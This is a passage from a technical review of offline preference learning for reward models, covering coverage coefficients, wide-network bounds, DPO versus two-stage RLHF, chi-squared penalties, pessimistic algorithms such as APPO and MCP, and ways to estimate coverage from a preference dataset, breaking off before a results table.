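A ReLU can be active in a small region and zero everywhere else. For example, if w and x have length 1, the unit max(0, ⟨w, x⟩ − 0.9) equals 0.1 at x = w and zero at every x more than about 26 degrees from w. A circle has room for 13 points at least 26 degrees apart, while a sphere in 20 dimensions has room for more than ten million. For each point, there is a unit that is active there and zero at all the others. A learner that has tried all but one of the points may therefore still have no information about the last one.

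Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) show in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* that finding a nearly best action can take a number of trials that grows exponentially with the input dimension, even when the rewards are noiseless and come from a one-layer network. They therefore aim for a local maximum, an action that no small change improves. *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (2023) uses a dimension that is never larger than the eluder dimension but also grows exponentially for ReLU units.

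These are worst-case results, because the eluder dimension describes the hardest sequence of responses for a class. C depends on a particular dataset and target policy, so it can be small even when the eluder dimension is enormous. If the data are spread evenly over the ten million points and the target policy uses half of them equally often, the density ratio is at most 2, so C is at most about 0.7 for any reward class. C can also be infinite when the eluder dimension is small. The class a·x + k·max(0, x − 1) is linear in two known features, so its eluder dimension grows only like log(1/ε), but C is infinite for data on [−1, 1] and a target at 2.

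### Wide networks and slowly changing features

One way to get a finite bound is to assume the network is so wide that no single weight has to change much during training. The network then stays close to a linear function of its weights, with the gradients at its starting weights as fixed features. The inner product of two responses' gradients is the neural tangent kernel, so the regularized coverage coefficient for kernel classes applies.

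Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, prove a bound of this kind for a learner that chooses its own comparisons, and note that it also applies to reward models trained on human preferences. For any two responses x and x′ under consideration, the error in the estimated reward gap is at most

ν · σ(x, x′) + 2ε_m.

Here σ(x, x′) measures how poorly earlier comparisons cover the difference between the two responses' starting gradients, and ν sets the width of the confidence interval. The remainder ε_m accounts for the network not being exactly linear. Apart from logarithms and constants, it is proportional to t^(4/3)/m^(1/6) after t comparisons with layers of width m, so keeping it constant when the number of comparisons doubles requires layers 256 times as wide. The remainder in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward* (2022) shrinks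 more slowly with width, like m^(−1/12), so halving it takes layers about 4,100 times as wide. The proofs require these widths, but real networks may behave almost linearly at smaller ones.

*VIPeR* (2023), which analyzes offline learning with observed rewards, notes that the neural tangent kernel, like other common kernels, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Wide networks therefore still require a limit on the reward's kernel norm, which Verma and colleagues also assume.

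Adding pessimism to a wide network can also have side effects, because training it to give low values for some inputs changes its predictions for related inputs, including ones where a low value is wrong. *Offline Neural Contextual Bandits* (2021) studies pessimistic learning with wide networks, again with observed rewards. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) constructs a one-step problem with rotational symmetry in which a certain level of pessimism makes the trained policy choose badly, with high probability, in a state absent from training. The loss grows in proportion to the size of the reward at stake. FREEHAND instead checks each policy against a whole confidence set of rewards.

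#### When the encoder moves a little

The linear coverage coefficient applies again when the encoder is frozen and the head is linear, but developers often train the encoder too. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to design a valid confidence bound for slowly changing features. A simple bound is possible if the true reward is linear in the original features and the changes are small.

Suppose training moves each response's feature vector by at most ρ, on the data and at the target, and the head's weights have length at most B. The movement changes any reward gap by at most 2Bρ. If the learned reward has an error of ε on the data, a purely linear reward with the same head has an error of at most ε + 2Bρ. The error at the target is therefore at most

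C_lin · (ε + 2Bρ) + 2Bρ.

With C_lin = 2, B = 1 and ρ = 0.01, the movement adds at most 0.06 points. A developer can measure ρ without new labels by comparing the features of sampled responses before and after training. However, this comparison doesn't test whether the true reward is linear in the original features.

### Which function training selects

A network class can contain many functions that fit the data perfectly, but training returns only one. In the first ReLU example, max(0, x − 1) is zero on every response in the data, so changing k has no effect on the likelihood. Gradient descent alone leaves k at its starting value, while weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls it towards zero. A network that starts with k = 0 will therefore extend the line x to the target, even though the class allows any value there.

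Xu and colleagues (2021) study this behaviour more generally in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. They prove that two-layer ReLU networks trained in the wide-network regime approach a linear function along any ray from the origin. Under further conditions on the network and the data, the networks recover a linear target function exactly. They therefore tend to predict poorly away from the data when the target function remains nonlinear there.

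The line can also have the wrong slope. Consider a network with two hidden units that switch at the edges of the data:

r(x) = p·max(0, 1 + x) − q·max(0, 1 − x).

Between −1 and 1, this equals (p + q)x plus a constant, so comparisons in that range determine only p + q. Above 1, the slope is p. If the data imply p + q = 1, all the following networks fit equally well.

| p | q | Predicted gain from x = 1 to x = 2 |
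|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose gradient descent trains only p and q, starting both at zero. Every comparison changes them by the same amount, so with enough data both end near 1/2. If p starts one point above q, that gap remains, and the result is close to the first row. In each case, the trained network makes a definite prediction at x = 2, but the prediction depends on the starting weights.

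A norm limit can make the answer unique, but this adds an assumption. Every row of the table remains possible if p² + q² can be at most 1, but only the middle row remains if it can be at most 1/2. Realizability then requires the true reward to have a slope of 1/2 for responses above 1, and we cannot check this by comparing responses between −1 and 1.

The same distinction applies to larger networks. A theorem about training can narrow down which r the learner returns, but the reward error is r* − r, and people's preferences determine r*. A training bias helps if people's preferences follow the same pattern outside the data. It is harmful if, for example, r* rises with length over the observed range but falls for very long answers. The reward models in *Helping or Herding?* diverge, which is some evidence that training does not settle on a single extrapolation.

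*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes fine-tuning the reward model to be pessimistic in order to control which function is selected. It reports that optimizing this reward directly, without the usual penalty for moving away from a starting policy, produced a high-quality policy. Its theorem assumes that the class contains the true reward and uses Zhan and colleagues' coverage coefficient C, so it gives no useful bound when C is infinite. The experiment is evidence that the trained model worked on the tested problem, but not that its class has good coverage.

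### Tests on unfamiliar responses

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing a policy against a learned reward first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Such experiments change many properties of the responses at once. Recent tests instead compare a reward model's accuracy before and after a specific change to its inputs.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) transforms the inputs to reward models in ways that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing. Leading reward models became substantially less accurate even after minor changes, and some fell well below the 50% expected from guessing.

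Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. This roughly halved the drop in accuracy on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, a standard test set, and improved robustness to other kinds of transformation. The training changed which function the network learned without changing the kind of network, so these results favour an explanation based on training over one based on the function class alone. They are also evidence against assuming that a pretrained network's features automatically ignore irrelevant wording.

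*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports a more encouraging result for reward models with a linear head on a language model's internal features. In a controlled experiment, such models were trained on short answers that agreed or disagreed with a statement, and they still ranked the answers correctly after rewording. This fits the earlier account of training with fixed features. But the task was very simple, and agreement is probably easier to recognize from a language model's features than the quality of a long answer.

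Both tests measure how often a model ranks two responses correctly, but a policy's loss also depends on the size of the errors. The tests also detect errors only on the kinds of responses they include. In the first ReLU example, a test on responses between −1 and 1 cannot distinguish k = 0 from k = −3. Comparing x = 2 with x = 1 would distinguish them, because the response at 2 would win about 73% of the time if k = 0 and about 12% if k = −3.

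## Rewards defined by a policy, as in direct preference optimization

Many developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits a language model's own response probabilities to the comparisons. DPO still has a reward class, because every policy the model can represent corresponds to a reward function.

### From policies to rewards

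DPO starts from the usual penalized objective,

J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the starting policy and β is the strength of the penalty. The best policy for a reward r multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

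The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts the other term into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and picks the policy that maximizes it. For a policy class Π, the reward class therefore consists of the functions β log(π/π_ref) for π in Π, plus an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Realizability means that Π contains π*_β, the best policy for the true reward r* under the penalty.

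The starting policy drops out of the reward error. Apart from a constant for each prompt, the error of the reward implied by π is

g = β log(π*_β/π).

The coverage coefficient C therefore depends on how the log-probabilities of policies in the class can differ from one another.

A log-linear policy gives each response a probability proportional to e^⟨θ,φ(x,y)⟩. The log-ratio of two such policies is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so every reward error is linear in the features. If the starting policy is also log-linear, with weights θ_ref, the rewards themselves are linear, with weights β(θ − θ_ref). Linear coverage then applies for any β.

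Suppose the shop's starting policy sends each of the four replies a quarter of the time, but its comparisons come from an older system that never sent the right-and-courteous reply. Accuracy and politeness are worth one point each, and β = 1. The best policy then sends the right-and-courteous reply 53% of the time, each reply with only one of these traits 20% of the time, and the wrong-and-curt reply 7% of the time.

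A log-linear policy with the two traits as features must satisfy

π(1,1)/π(1,0) = π(0,1)/π(0,0).

Courtesy multiplies a reply's probability by the same factor whether or not the reply is accurate. Comparisons among the first three replies determine this factor, which in turn determines the probability of the fourth. As in the linear class, C is 2 for a target that always sends the fourth reply. For the best policy under the penalty, C is about 1.2.

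An unrestricted policy class can give the four replies any positive probabilities, so it can imply any four rewards, up to a shared constant. The implied reward class is therefore the class of all functions, and C is infinite. The next table shows three policies that fit every comparison among the first three replies equally well.

| Wrong and curt | Each one-trait reply | Right and courteous | Implied reward of the last reply, relative to wrong and curt |
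|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 42% | 1% | −2.7 |
| 7% | 20% | 53% | 2.0 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 99% | 6.5 |

The first three replies keep the same proportions in every row, and the labels depend only on those proportions.

#### When the class leaves out the best policy

A small policy class can violate realizability. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that DPO then finds the available reward closest to r*, measured by a KL divergence that weights pairs by how often people compared them. The resulting policy can reverse people's preferences, even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

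For example, suppose the shop uses the log-linear class, but the right-and-courteous reply is worth only half a point, less than either one-trait reply. If the data only include comparisons among the first three replies, DPO fits a weight of 1 to each trait. If all four replies are equally common in the data, both weights fall to about 0.23, even though the customers are the same. Both policies favour the right-and-courteous reply over the right-and-curt one, although customers prefer the curt one.

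*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares DPO with two-stage RLHF, which first fits a reward model and then trains a policy on it. With unlimited data and exact optimization, both methods give the same policy if the reward class contains r* and the policy class contains the best policy. They can give different policies if the reward class contains r* but the policy class does not contain the best policy.

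### DPO must also cover the policy it returns

Even when the class is realizable and C is small for the target, DPO can fail because it has no pessimism. Let r̂ be the reward implied by the policy π̂ that DPO returns, and let g = r* − r̂. Since π̂ is the best policy for r̂ under the penalty, it scores at least as well as π*_β when r̂ is the reward. The KL terms cancel, which leaves

J(π*_β) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*_β[g] − E_π̂[g].

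The first term on the right is how much the fitted reward underrates the best policy, and FREEHAND's bound has a similar term. The second is how much the fitted reward overrates π̂, the policy that DPO returned. Pessimism removes this second term from FREEHAND's bound, but a DPO analysis has to control it. Because π̂ depends on the labels, the analysis usually requires coverage of every policy that DPO might return.

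The reward class determines how strict this requirement is. With log-linear policies and the original refund data, C is at most 2 for any target. The right-hand side is at most 3 times the data error, and it reaches that limit when one policy always sends the right-and-courteous reply and the other always sends the wrong-and-curt one. With unrestricted policies, there is no finite limit.

Jia and colleagues prove a DPO guarantee for multi-step tasks with deterministic transitions. They assume that a finite class Π of Markov policies contains π*_β, that total rewards lie between 0 and R, and that both trajectories in each comparison come from the starting policy. They also assume that

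|log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ))| ≤ R/β

for every policy in Π and every trajectory τ, which keeps the implied rewards between −R and R. The shortfall in the penalized objective is then bounded, up to a constant, by the same expression as in their theorem for fitted rewards, with |Π| in place of |G| and the largest per-step ratio M_step of any policy in Π in place of M. The bound needs the largest ratio because DPO could return any policy in the class. A single badly covered policy in Π can make the bound large, even if DPO is unlikely to return it. The log-ratio assumption does limit the damage, since it keeps every trajectory's density ratio, and so M_step, at or below e^(R/β). For R = 1, this ceiling is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

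### Global coverage and coverage within a KL ball

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and two-stage RLHF need different coverage. Early work often treated the two as equivalent because they use the same comparisons. "Online" here means that RLHF draws new responses from the current policy during training and scores them with the reward model, without collecting new human labels.

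They define two conditions for comparisons drawn from π_ref. Global coverage requires that no policy gives any response more than C_glo times its probability under π_ref. Since some policy always gives the rarest response, every response must have a probability of at least 1/C_glo under π_ref. KL-ball coverage limits the same ratio to C_KL, but only for policies whose average KL divergence from π_ref is below a chosen value.

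#### The counterexample

Suppose there are three possible responses, and the starting policy never produces the third. If the reward implied by a DPO policy is too low by the same small amount, s, on the first two, the policy gives each of them e^(−s/β) times its correct probability and gives the remaining 1 − e^(−s/β) to the third. With s = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the third response gets almost 10% of the probability. The DPO policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is infinite, so the penalized objective is minus infinity.

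The error is the same for both responses that people compared, so it does not change any predicted preference, and more labels cannot reveal it. However, the infinite loss comes from the KL penalty, whether or not the third response is bad.

#### The two guarantees

Let ε² be the fitted reward's mean squared error on responses from π_ref. Under global coverage, Song and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall is at most a constant times C_glo · ε. For RLHF they replace C_glo with C_KL, provided that the learned rewards lie between −B and B. In the proof, the KL penalty is zero for π_ref, and the RLHF policy must do at least as well as π_ref on learned reward minus penalty. Its penalty therefore can't exceed the largest possible gain in reward, 2B. Since the penalty is β times the KL divergence from π_ref, that divergence is at most 2B/β.

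KL-ball coverage can still be a strong requirement. Suppose the starting policy gives a particular response with probability one in a million. A policy that raises this probability to 10%, and keeps the other responses in proportion, has a KL divergence of only about 1.1 from the starting policy but a density ratio of 100,000 on that response. Song and colleagues conjecture that covering a single target policy is not enough for RLHF with a KL penalty for this reason.

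The separation also depends on limiting RLHF's learned rewards but not DPO's implied rewards. Song and colleagues justify this by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize the output of a reward model, while no natural policy class limits the implied rewards. They also show that first removing every policy with a KL divergence above 2B/β from the class would give DPO the same guarantee as RLHF. Jia and colleagues' log-ratio assumption rules out the counterexample in a similar way.

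Filtering a language model's policy class like this is impractical, so Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, instead adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates the penalty on unlabelled responses from the current policy. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO's summaries beat human-written references 50.5% of the time according to GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO's. HyPO's KL divergence from the starting policy was also lower, at 49 rather than DPO's 69. These results support the claim that DPO's own regularization is too weak on responses outside its training data, though HyPO still did worse than standard RLHF.

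#### Extrapolation with and without features

A synthetic experiment in the same paper shows how much the policy class matters. It has 100 responses with 16 features each, and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50, which do not include the best response. With log-linear policies, both DPO and RLHF raised the probability of the best response during training, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data fell.

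The researchers then removed the features, so that each of 500 responses had its own free parameter, and collected comparisons among half of the responses. DPO again moved probability to unseen responses, but the comparisons now gave no information about which of these were good. This matches the calculation for the refund example.

### A chi-squared penalty

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) changes the penalty so that a DPO-like method needs coverage of only one target policy. The method, χPO, replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and clips the implied reward differences. The added z corresponds to a chi-squared penalty, and log z keeps some KL penalty, which the method needs to write the reward in terms of the policy.

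The main idea is easier to see without the KL part. Let D(π) be the average density ratio E_π[π/π_ref], which is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, and let π̂ maximize E_π[r̂] − β · D(π). For any target policy π, the argument used for DPO gives

E_π[r*] − E_π̂[r*] ≤ E_π[g] − E_π̂[g] + β · D(π) − β · D(π̂).

Suppose the fitted reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on the compared pairs. By the unrestricted chi-squared result, each policy's average error, relative to the average on the data, is at most sqrt(D) · ε. The terms that involve π̂ therefore add up to at most

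sqrt(D(π̂)) · ε − β · D(π̂) ≤ ε²/(4β).

This limit holds however badly the data cover π̂, because the penalty grows faster than the possible error. What remains depends only on the target:

shortfall ≤ sqrt(D(π)) · ε + β · D(π) + ε²/(4β).

The best choice of β makes this 2 · sqrt(D(π)) · ε. The published theorem has the same form, up to constants and factors that depend on the range of rewards. It assumes that both responses in every comparison come from π_ref and that the class contains the best policy under the combined penalty. A KL penalty alone cannot offset the possible error, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the density ratio while the possible error grows with the square root of that ratio.

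#### An example with 100 comparisons

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses and two candidate rewards. One candidate assigns a reward of 1 to the first of two rare responses and 0 to the second, and the other swaps these values. With 100 comparisons, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both candidates then fit the labels equally well, and maximum likelihood may select the wrong one. The next table shows the resulting policies for β = 0.1.

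| Response | Starting policy | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 93% |
| Common and bad | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 4% |
| Rare and good | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Rare and bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 60% | 3% |

DPO's average true reward is 0.20, below the starting policy's 0.26, while χPO's is 0.47. Both methods use the same wrong reward. A larger β would protect DPO here but keep it close to the starting policy. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to prove that no value of β works well for DPO.

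DPO also makes every response in the dataset less likely in this example. The preferred responses also became less likely in Song and colleagues' log-linear experiment, but there the probability moved to the best response. A fall in the probability of the training responses therefore does not show whether DPO is extrapolating well or badly.

χPO's guarantee gives up class-relative coverage in exchange for depending on a single target. If the right-and-courteous reply makes up 1% of the refund data, sqrt(D) is 10 for the policy that always sends it, even if the policy class is log-linear and C is only 1.9. Huang and colleagues say that coverage measures that reflect the structure of the class seem out of reach for their techniques. The best β also depends on D(π) and ε, which the developer doesn't know exactly. A default β proportional to 1/√N gives a bound that grows with D(π) instead of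 its square root.

### Greedy learning under a KL penalty

Some results from 2025, which measure success differently and make different assumptions about coverage, appear to show that greedy learning from comparisons is safe.

*Beyond RLHF* drops the reward and assumes that preferences reveal a target policy π* directly. People prefer response a to response b with probability π*(a)^γ/(π*(a)^γ + π*(b)^γ), for a known γ. The maximum-likelihood policy π̂ then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

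KL(π*‖π̂) ≤ constant × (C_Π/γ²) · log(|Π|/δ)/N.

C_Π is the squared-error coverage coefficient described earlier, taken over the policy class. In the refund example with γ = 1, when π* is the policy that sends the right-and-courteous reply 53% of the time, C_Π is about 4.6 for log-linear policies and infinite for unrestricted ones.

This coefficient involves only the target's responses because the divergence is an average over those responses. The theorem also assumes a bound on the centred log-probabilities of every policy in the class, and its constant depends on that bound. The fast 1/N rate applies to the divergence. For a reward between 0 and 1, a divergence of K guarantees only that the two policies' average rewards differ by at most √(K/2), so the bound on the difference in average reward shrinks like 1/√N.

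Wu and colleagues keep the reward and the KL penalty. Writing η for 1/β, they prove that a greedy learner comes within ε of the best penalized objective, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of comparisons is at least

6η · e^(2η+1) · C_pair · log(|G|/δ)/ε.

Here rewards lie between 0 and 1, and C_pair is the largest density ratio between pairs of responses from the starting policy and pairs in the data. The exponential factor reflects the earlier limit of e^η on density ratios under a KL penalty. It replaces an explicit requirement that the data cover every policy the learner might return.

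With a thousand candidate rewards, a 5% risk of failure, ε = 0.1 and data from the starting policy, the formula requires about 12,000 comparisons at η = 1 and about 180 million at η = 5. The factor can be far larger than necessary. In the refund example, the density ratio of any policy to a uniform starting policy is at most 4, whatever η is. For log-linear policies, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that a coefficient based on feature variation can be much smaller than its exponential upper bound.

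A small shortfall in the penalized objective does not guarantee a small shortfall in reward. For any target policy π, it implies only that

E_π[r*] − E_π̂[r*] ≤ ε + KL(π‖π_ref)/η.

If the target always gives a response with a starting probability of 1%, its KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. Reducing the last term to 0.1 then requires η = 46, which makes the factor e^(2η) about 10⁴⁰. The 1/ε rate is therefore consistent with the earlier lower bound for unpenalized reward, under which the number of comparisons grows like 1/ε².

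#### What pessimism adds

Pessimism can remove the exponential factor. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, subtract from each fitted reward a penalty based on the D²-divergence, the earlier measure of how poorly the data cover an individual response. With observed rewards, the number of samples they need is roughly

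η · D²_π · log(N_G)/ε,

where D²_π is the average of this divergence over the responses of the best penalized policy. The coefficient depends on the reward class and on a single policy. They extend the analysis to comparisons, and they prove a lower bound that grows in proportion to the best policy's largest density ratio.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work out when the fast rate ends. Their setting has S prompts, A unrelated responses per prompt, and observed rewards, and M is the largest density ratio for the best penalized policy. Ignoring logarithms, the pessimistic learner's shortfall after n samples is about ηSAM/n when η is below sqrt(n/(SAM)), and about sqrt(SAM/n), the usual slow rate, when η is larger. They prove matching lower bounds for both ranges. With one prompt, four responses, M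 = 4 and 10,000 samples, the rate changes at η of about 25.

Zhao and colleagues also find that, with some penalties, learning under the penalized objective requires neither pessimism nor a coverage condition. These penalties are divergences defined by a strongly convex function, such as the chi-squared divergence but not KL. The result agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that a chi-squared penalty provides the caution that a KL penalty lacks. To compete with a target policy on reward alone, though, the learner must still account for the target's own penalty, which for chi-squared grows with the target's density ratio.

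#### When the data come from another policy

Most of these results assume that the starting policy generated the comparisons. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) points out this assumption in several recent analyses and instead allows a separate data-collecting policy, which must cover the best penalized policy. Wu and colleagues also allow separate data, but their coefficient is infinite if the starting policy gives even one response that is missing from the data, as in the refund example.

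Developers often reuse comparisons of other models' responses, and a policy can then stay close to the starting policy without staying close to the data. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that both DPO and χPO can fail in this setting. For every dataset size of two or more comparisons, they construct a problem with three responses in which the best one makes up more than half the data and a poor one is rare. With probability at least about 10%, the poor response appears in only one comparison and wins it. DPO then loses more than 0.15 points on a 0-to-1 scale for every β, and χPO does so for every β up to 1/3.

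## Estimating coverage from a preference dataset

A developer who wants to check coverage before relying on a learned policy can't compute C, because its definition contains the true reward r*. Zhan and colleagues also define an empirical version, C′, which averages the squared error over the N recorded comparisons:

C′ = max{0, sup over r in G of E[g(τ0) − g(τ1)] / sqrt((1/N) Σₙ (g(τₙ,0) − g(τₙ,1))²)}.

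Their proofs work with either version. The denominator of C′ uses only recorded responses, but g is still r* − r.

The all-pairs coefficient removes r* by using the difference between any two rewards in the class. Estimating it means searching for two rewards that assign nearly the same gap to every compared pair but differ as much as possible in the value they assign to the target policy relative to the reference. The search requires the compared responses and samples from the target and reference, but no labels. Under realizability, the largest ratio is at least C′. The best policy is usually unknown, but a developer can run the search for any policy that can be sampled.

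Labels can narrow the search to rewards that fit them. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) defines a trajectory's uncertainty as the largest disagreement about its reward between two functions in the confidence set. Like the error modulus, this uncertainty measures the size of a possible error, but it also includes the constant that comparisons can't detect. It can therefore stay large even for a trajectory that people have compared thousands of times. Subtracting the reference's average reward fixes this.

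The empirical coefficient can also differ greatly from C when the class is large. If right-and-courteous replies make up 1% of the refund data, C is about 7.0 for the class of all functions. But in a sample of 100 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that no comparison pairs such a reply with one of a different kind, and the empirical coefficient is then infinite.

### Linear rewards

For linear rewards, the search has an exact solution, the linear coverage coefficient C_lin, where Σ is averaged over the dataset. A developer can compute C_lin from the features alone.

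Adding a small λ to the diagonal of Σ, as Zhu and colleagues do, can make an uncovered direction look covered. The next table shows this for the original refund data and a target that always sends the right-and-courteous reply.

| Features | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.0001 | True C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, polite | 1.96 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Accurate, polite, accurate × polite | 10.2 | 100 | infinite |

With the interaction term, the coverage coefficient keeps growing like 1/√λ as the calculation is repeated with smaller values of λ, so it has no finite limit. A single run with λ = 0.01 would make coverage look poor but finite.

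### Neural networks

For a neural class, a developer can train two networks together to maximize their disagreement on the target policy's responses while keeping it small on the compared pairs. For any pair of networks, the ratio of the first disagreement to the second is a lower bound on the all-pairs coefficient, apart from sampling error. The developer should measure this ratio on fresh samples, since the networks may have overfit the samples used for the search. A large ratio shows that coverage is poor, but a small one does not guarantee good coverage, because the search may have missed a pair of networks with a larger ratio.

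An ensemble is a weaker form of this search. Its networks are trained separately on the same labels from different starting weights, and the spread of their predictions is the estimate of uncertainty. Training does not encourage their predictions to differ, so the networks may explore only a small part of the class.

A third option is to treat the outputs of the network's last hidden layer as features and apply the linear formula. This is exact if those features are fixed and only the final linear layer can change. If training can also change the features, the formula leaves out every reward that requires different ones.

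One small network shows how all three methods can fail. Suppose the shop's reward model is

r = a·accurate + b·polite + c·max(0, accurate + polite − t),

where training can change all four parameters. The data contain only the first three replies, and accuracy and politeness are each worth one point. C is infinite, because setting t = 1 gives an interaction that affects only the fourth reply. The estimates depend on where t starts:

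| Starting t | Ensemble spread on the fourth reply | Last-layer coefficient | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | infinite | grows without limit |

At t = 2.5, the hidden unit outputs zero for all four replies, so its parameters have zero gradient. Every ensemble member learns a = b = 1 and predicts a reward of 2 for the fourth reply. The last-layer formula uses only the two traits, and the gradient search never changes t.

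At t = 1, the unit is active on the fourth reply but still inactive on the data. The last-layer formula and the search now detect the problem. Ordinary training leaves c at its starting value in each network, so the ensemble's spread is the standard deviation of those starting values, which is 0.1 here. The same data would give a spread of 0.01 if the developer had started the networks closer together. Restarting the search from many values of t would help in this example, but a large network has too many possible features to try them all.

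Agreement within an ensemble can also add misleading data to the training set. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) generates trajectories with a learned model of the environment and labels pairs of them with an ensemble of reward models. To limit mistakes, it keeps only pairs for which the ensemble's predictions are confident and vary little. In the refund example with t = 2.5, every member gives the fourth reply an 88% chance of beating the wrong-and-curt one. If this pair passed the filter, the fourth reply would appear in the training data, and later coverage estimates would improve without any new evidence from customers.

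### Pessimism without a confidence set

Some algorithms avoid both the coverage estimate and FREEHAND's difficult search over a confidence set. Zhan and colleagues suggest turning the constraint on the reward into a penalty, a standard technique called Lagrangian relaxation:

max over π, min over r of E_π[r] − E_ν[r] − β · Σₙ log P_r(labelₙ).

A developer can alternate gradient steps on the policy and the reward. Zhan and colleagues don't prove a guarantee for this version or benchmark it, but they point to the success of a similar relaxation when rewards are observed.

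The choice of β is critical. Adapting FREEHAND's proof to this objective gives, up to constants,

shortfall ≤ C²κ²/(βN) + β · log(|G|/δ).

If β shrinks like 1/√N, both terms shrink at the same rate, and the bound grows with C² + 1, as it does for POWER. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, consider the same penalty with a weight of one on the average log-likelihood and reject it because it lacks a guarantee. That choice corresponds to β = 1/N, so the first term stays at C²κ² regardless of the number of comparisons.

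#### APPO

Kang and Oh's algorithm, APPO, first fits a reward r̂ by maximum likelihood. An adversary then looks for a reward r that gives the current policy a low value relative to the data, with a penalty of λ · D(r). D(r) is the average absolute difference between the reward gaps under r and r̂ over unlabelled pairs of trajectories. APPO then improves the policy under the adversary's reward and repeats the last two steps.

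Let C₁ be the largest ratio, over pairs of rewards in the class, of their disagreement on the target to their average absolute disagreement on the compared pairs. If λ is at least C₁, the adversary can't gain by moving away from r̂ when it rates the target policy. With exact optimization and known transitions, this leads to

shortfall ≤ (C₁ + λ) · D(r*).

On the original refund data, C₁ is 3 for rewards that are linear in the two traits. With D(r*) = 0.05, the bound is 0.35 points for λ = 4 and 1.65 for λ = 30. If λ is only 2, the adversary can lower both weights by one point and underrate the fourth reply by 0.44 points net of the penalty, and more comparisons don't reduce this error.

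Kang and Oh's theorem instead assumes that the optimal policy's largest trajectory density ratio, M, is finite, and requires λ to be above M but of the same order. Kang and Oh note that the analysis also works with a ratio of reward errors. Either way, the developer must know roughly how good the coverage is to set λ. The theorem also assumes realizable classes for rewards and transitions, and a class containing every relevant value function.

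Under these assumptions, the number of labelled comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε grows like M²κ²/ε², while the number of unlabelled trajectories grows like 1/ε⁴. M can be far larger than C, so using M can greatly increase the number of comparisons required.

#### Model-based Conservative Planning

In *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2026) let the adversary change the transition model as well as the reward model. Their algorithm, Model-based Conservative Planning (MCP), first fits both models, then applies a separate penalty to the adversary's changes to each. It does not need a class of value functions.

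The reward coefficient, C_R, compares average absolute errors on the target and the data. It is 3 for linear rewards on the original refund data. If the fourth reply makes up 1% of the data, C_R for the class of all functions is 50, compared with a C of about 7. A second coefficient, C_P, does the same for errors in the transition model. Ignoring the optimization error, which shrinks with more iterations, the shortfall is at most a constant times

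R · [κ · C_R · sqrt(log(N_G/δ)/N) + H · (C_P + M_P) · sqrt(log(N_P/δ)/N)],

where R is the reward range, H is the number of steps and N_P measures the size of the transition class. This requires 1/ε² samples, fewer than APPO's 1/ε⁴ unlabelled trajectories when ε is small.

M_P measures how well the data cover transitions under the policies that MCP passes through during training. A finite C_R and C_P are not enough if M_P is very large, although Wang and Zhou describe the guarantee as requiring coverage of only one policy. M_P also depends on the true transitions, so a developer can't calculate it in advance. M_P does not arise in one-step problems, such as choosing a whole response to a prompt.

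#### Results on robot tasks

Both papers test their algorithms on eight simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. The learner receives 500 or 1,000 comparisons of randomly chosen 25-step segments. A program labels each comparison using the true reward. If the two segments' total rewards differ by more than 12.5, it marks the one with the higher total as preferred, and otherwise it records a tie. So the labels do not have the random errors that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Kang and Oh chose datasets on which learning fails with random or constant rewards, because offline algorithms can sometimes succeed with a wrong reward.

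The next table averages the success rates that Wang and Zhou report. The ranks are among six preference-learning methods, and a lower rank is better.

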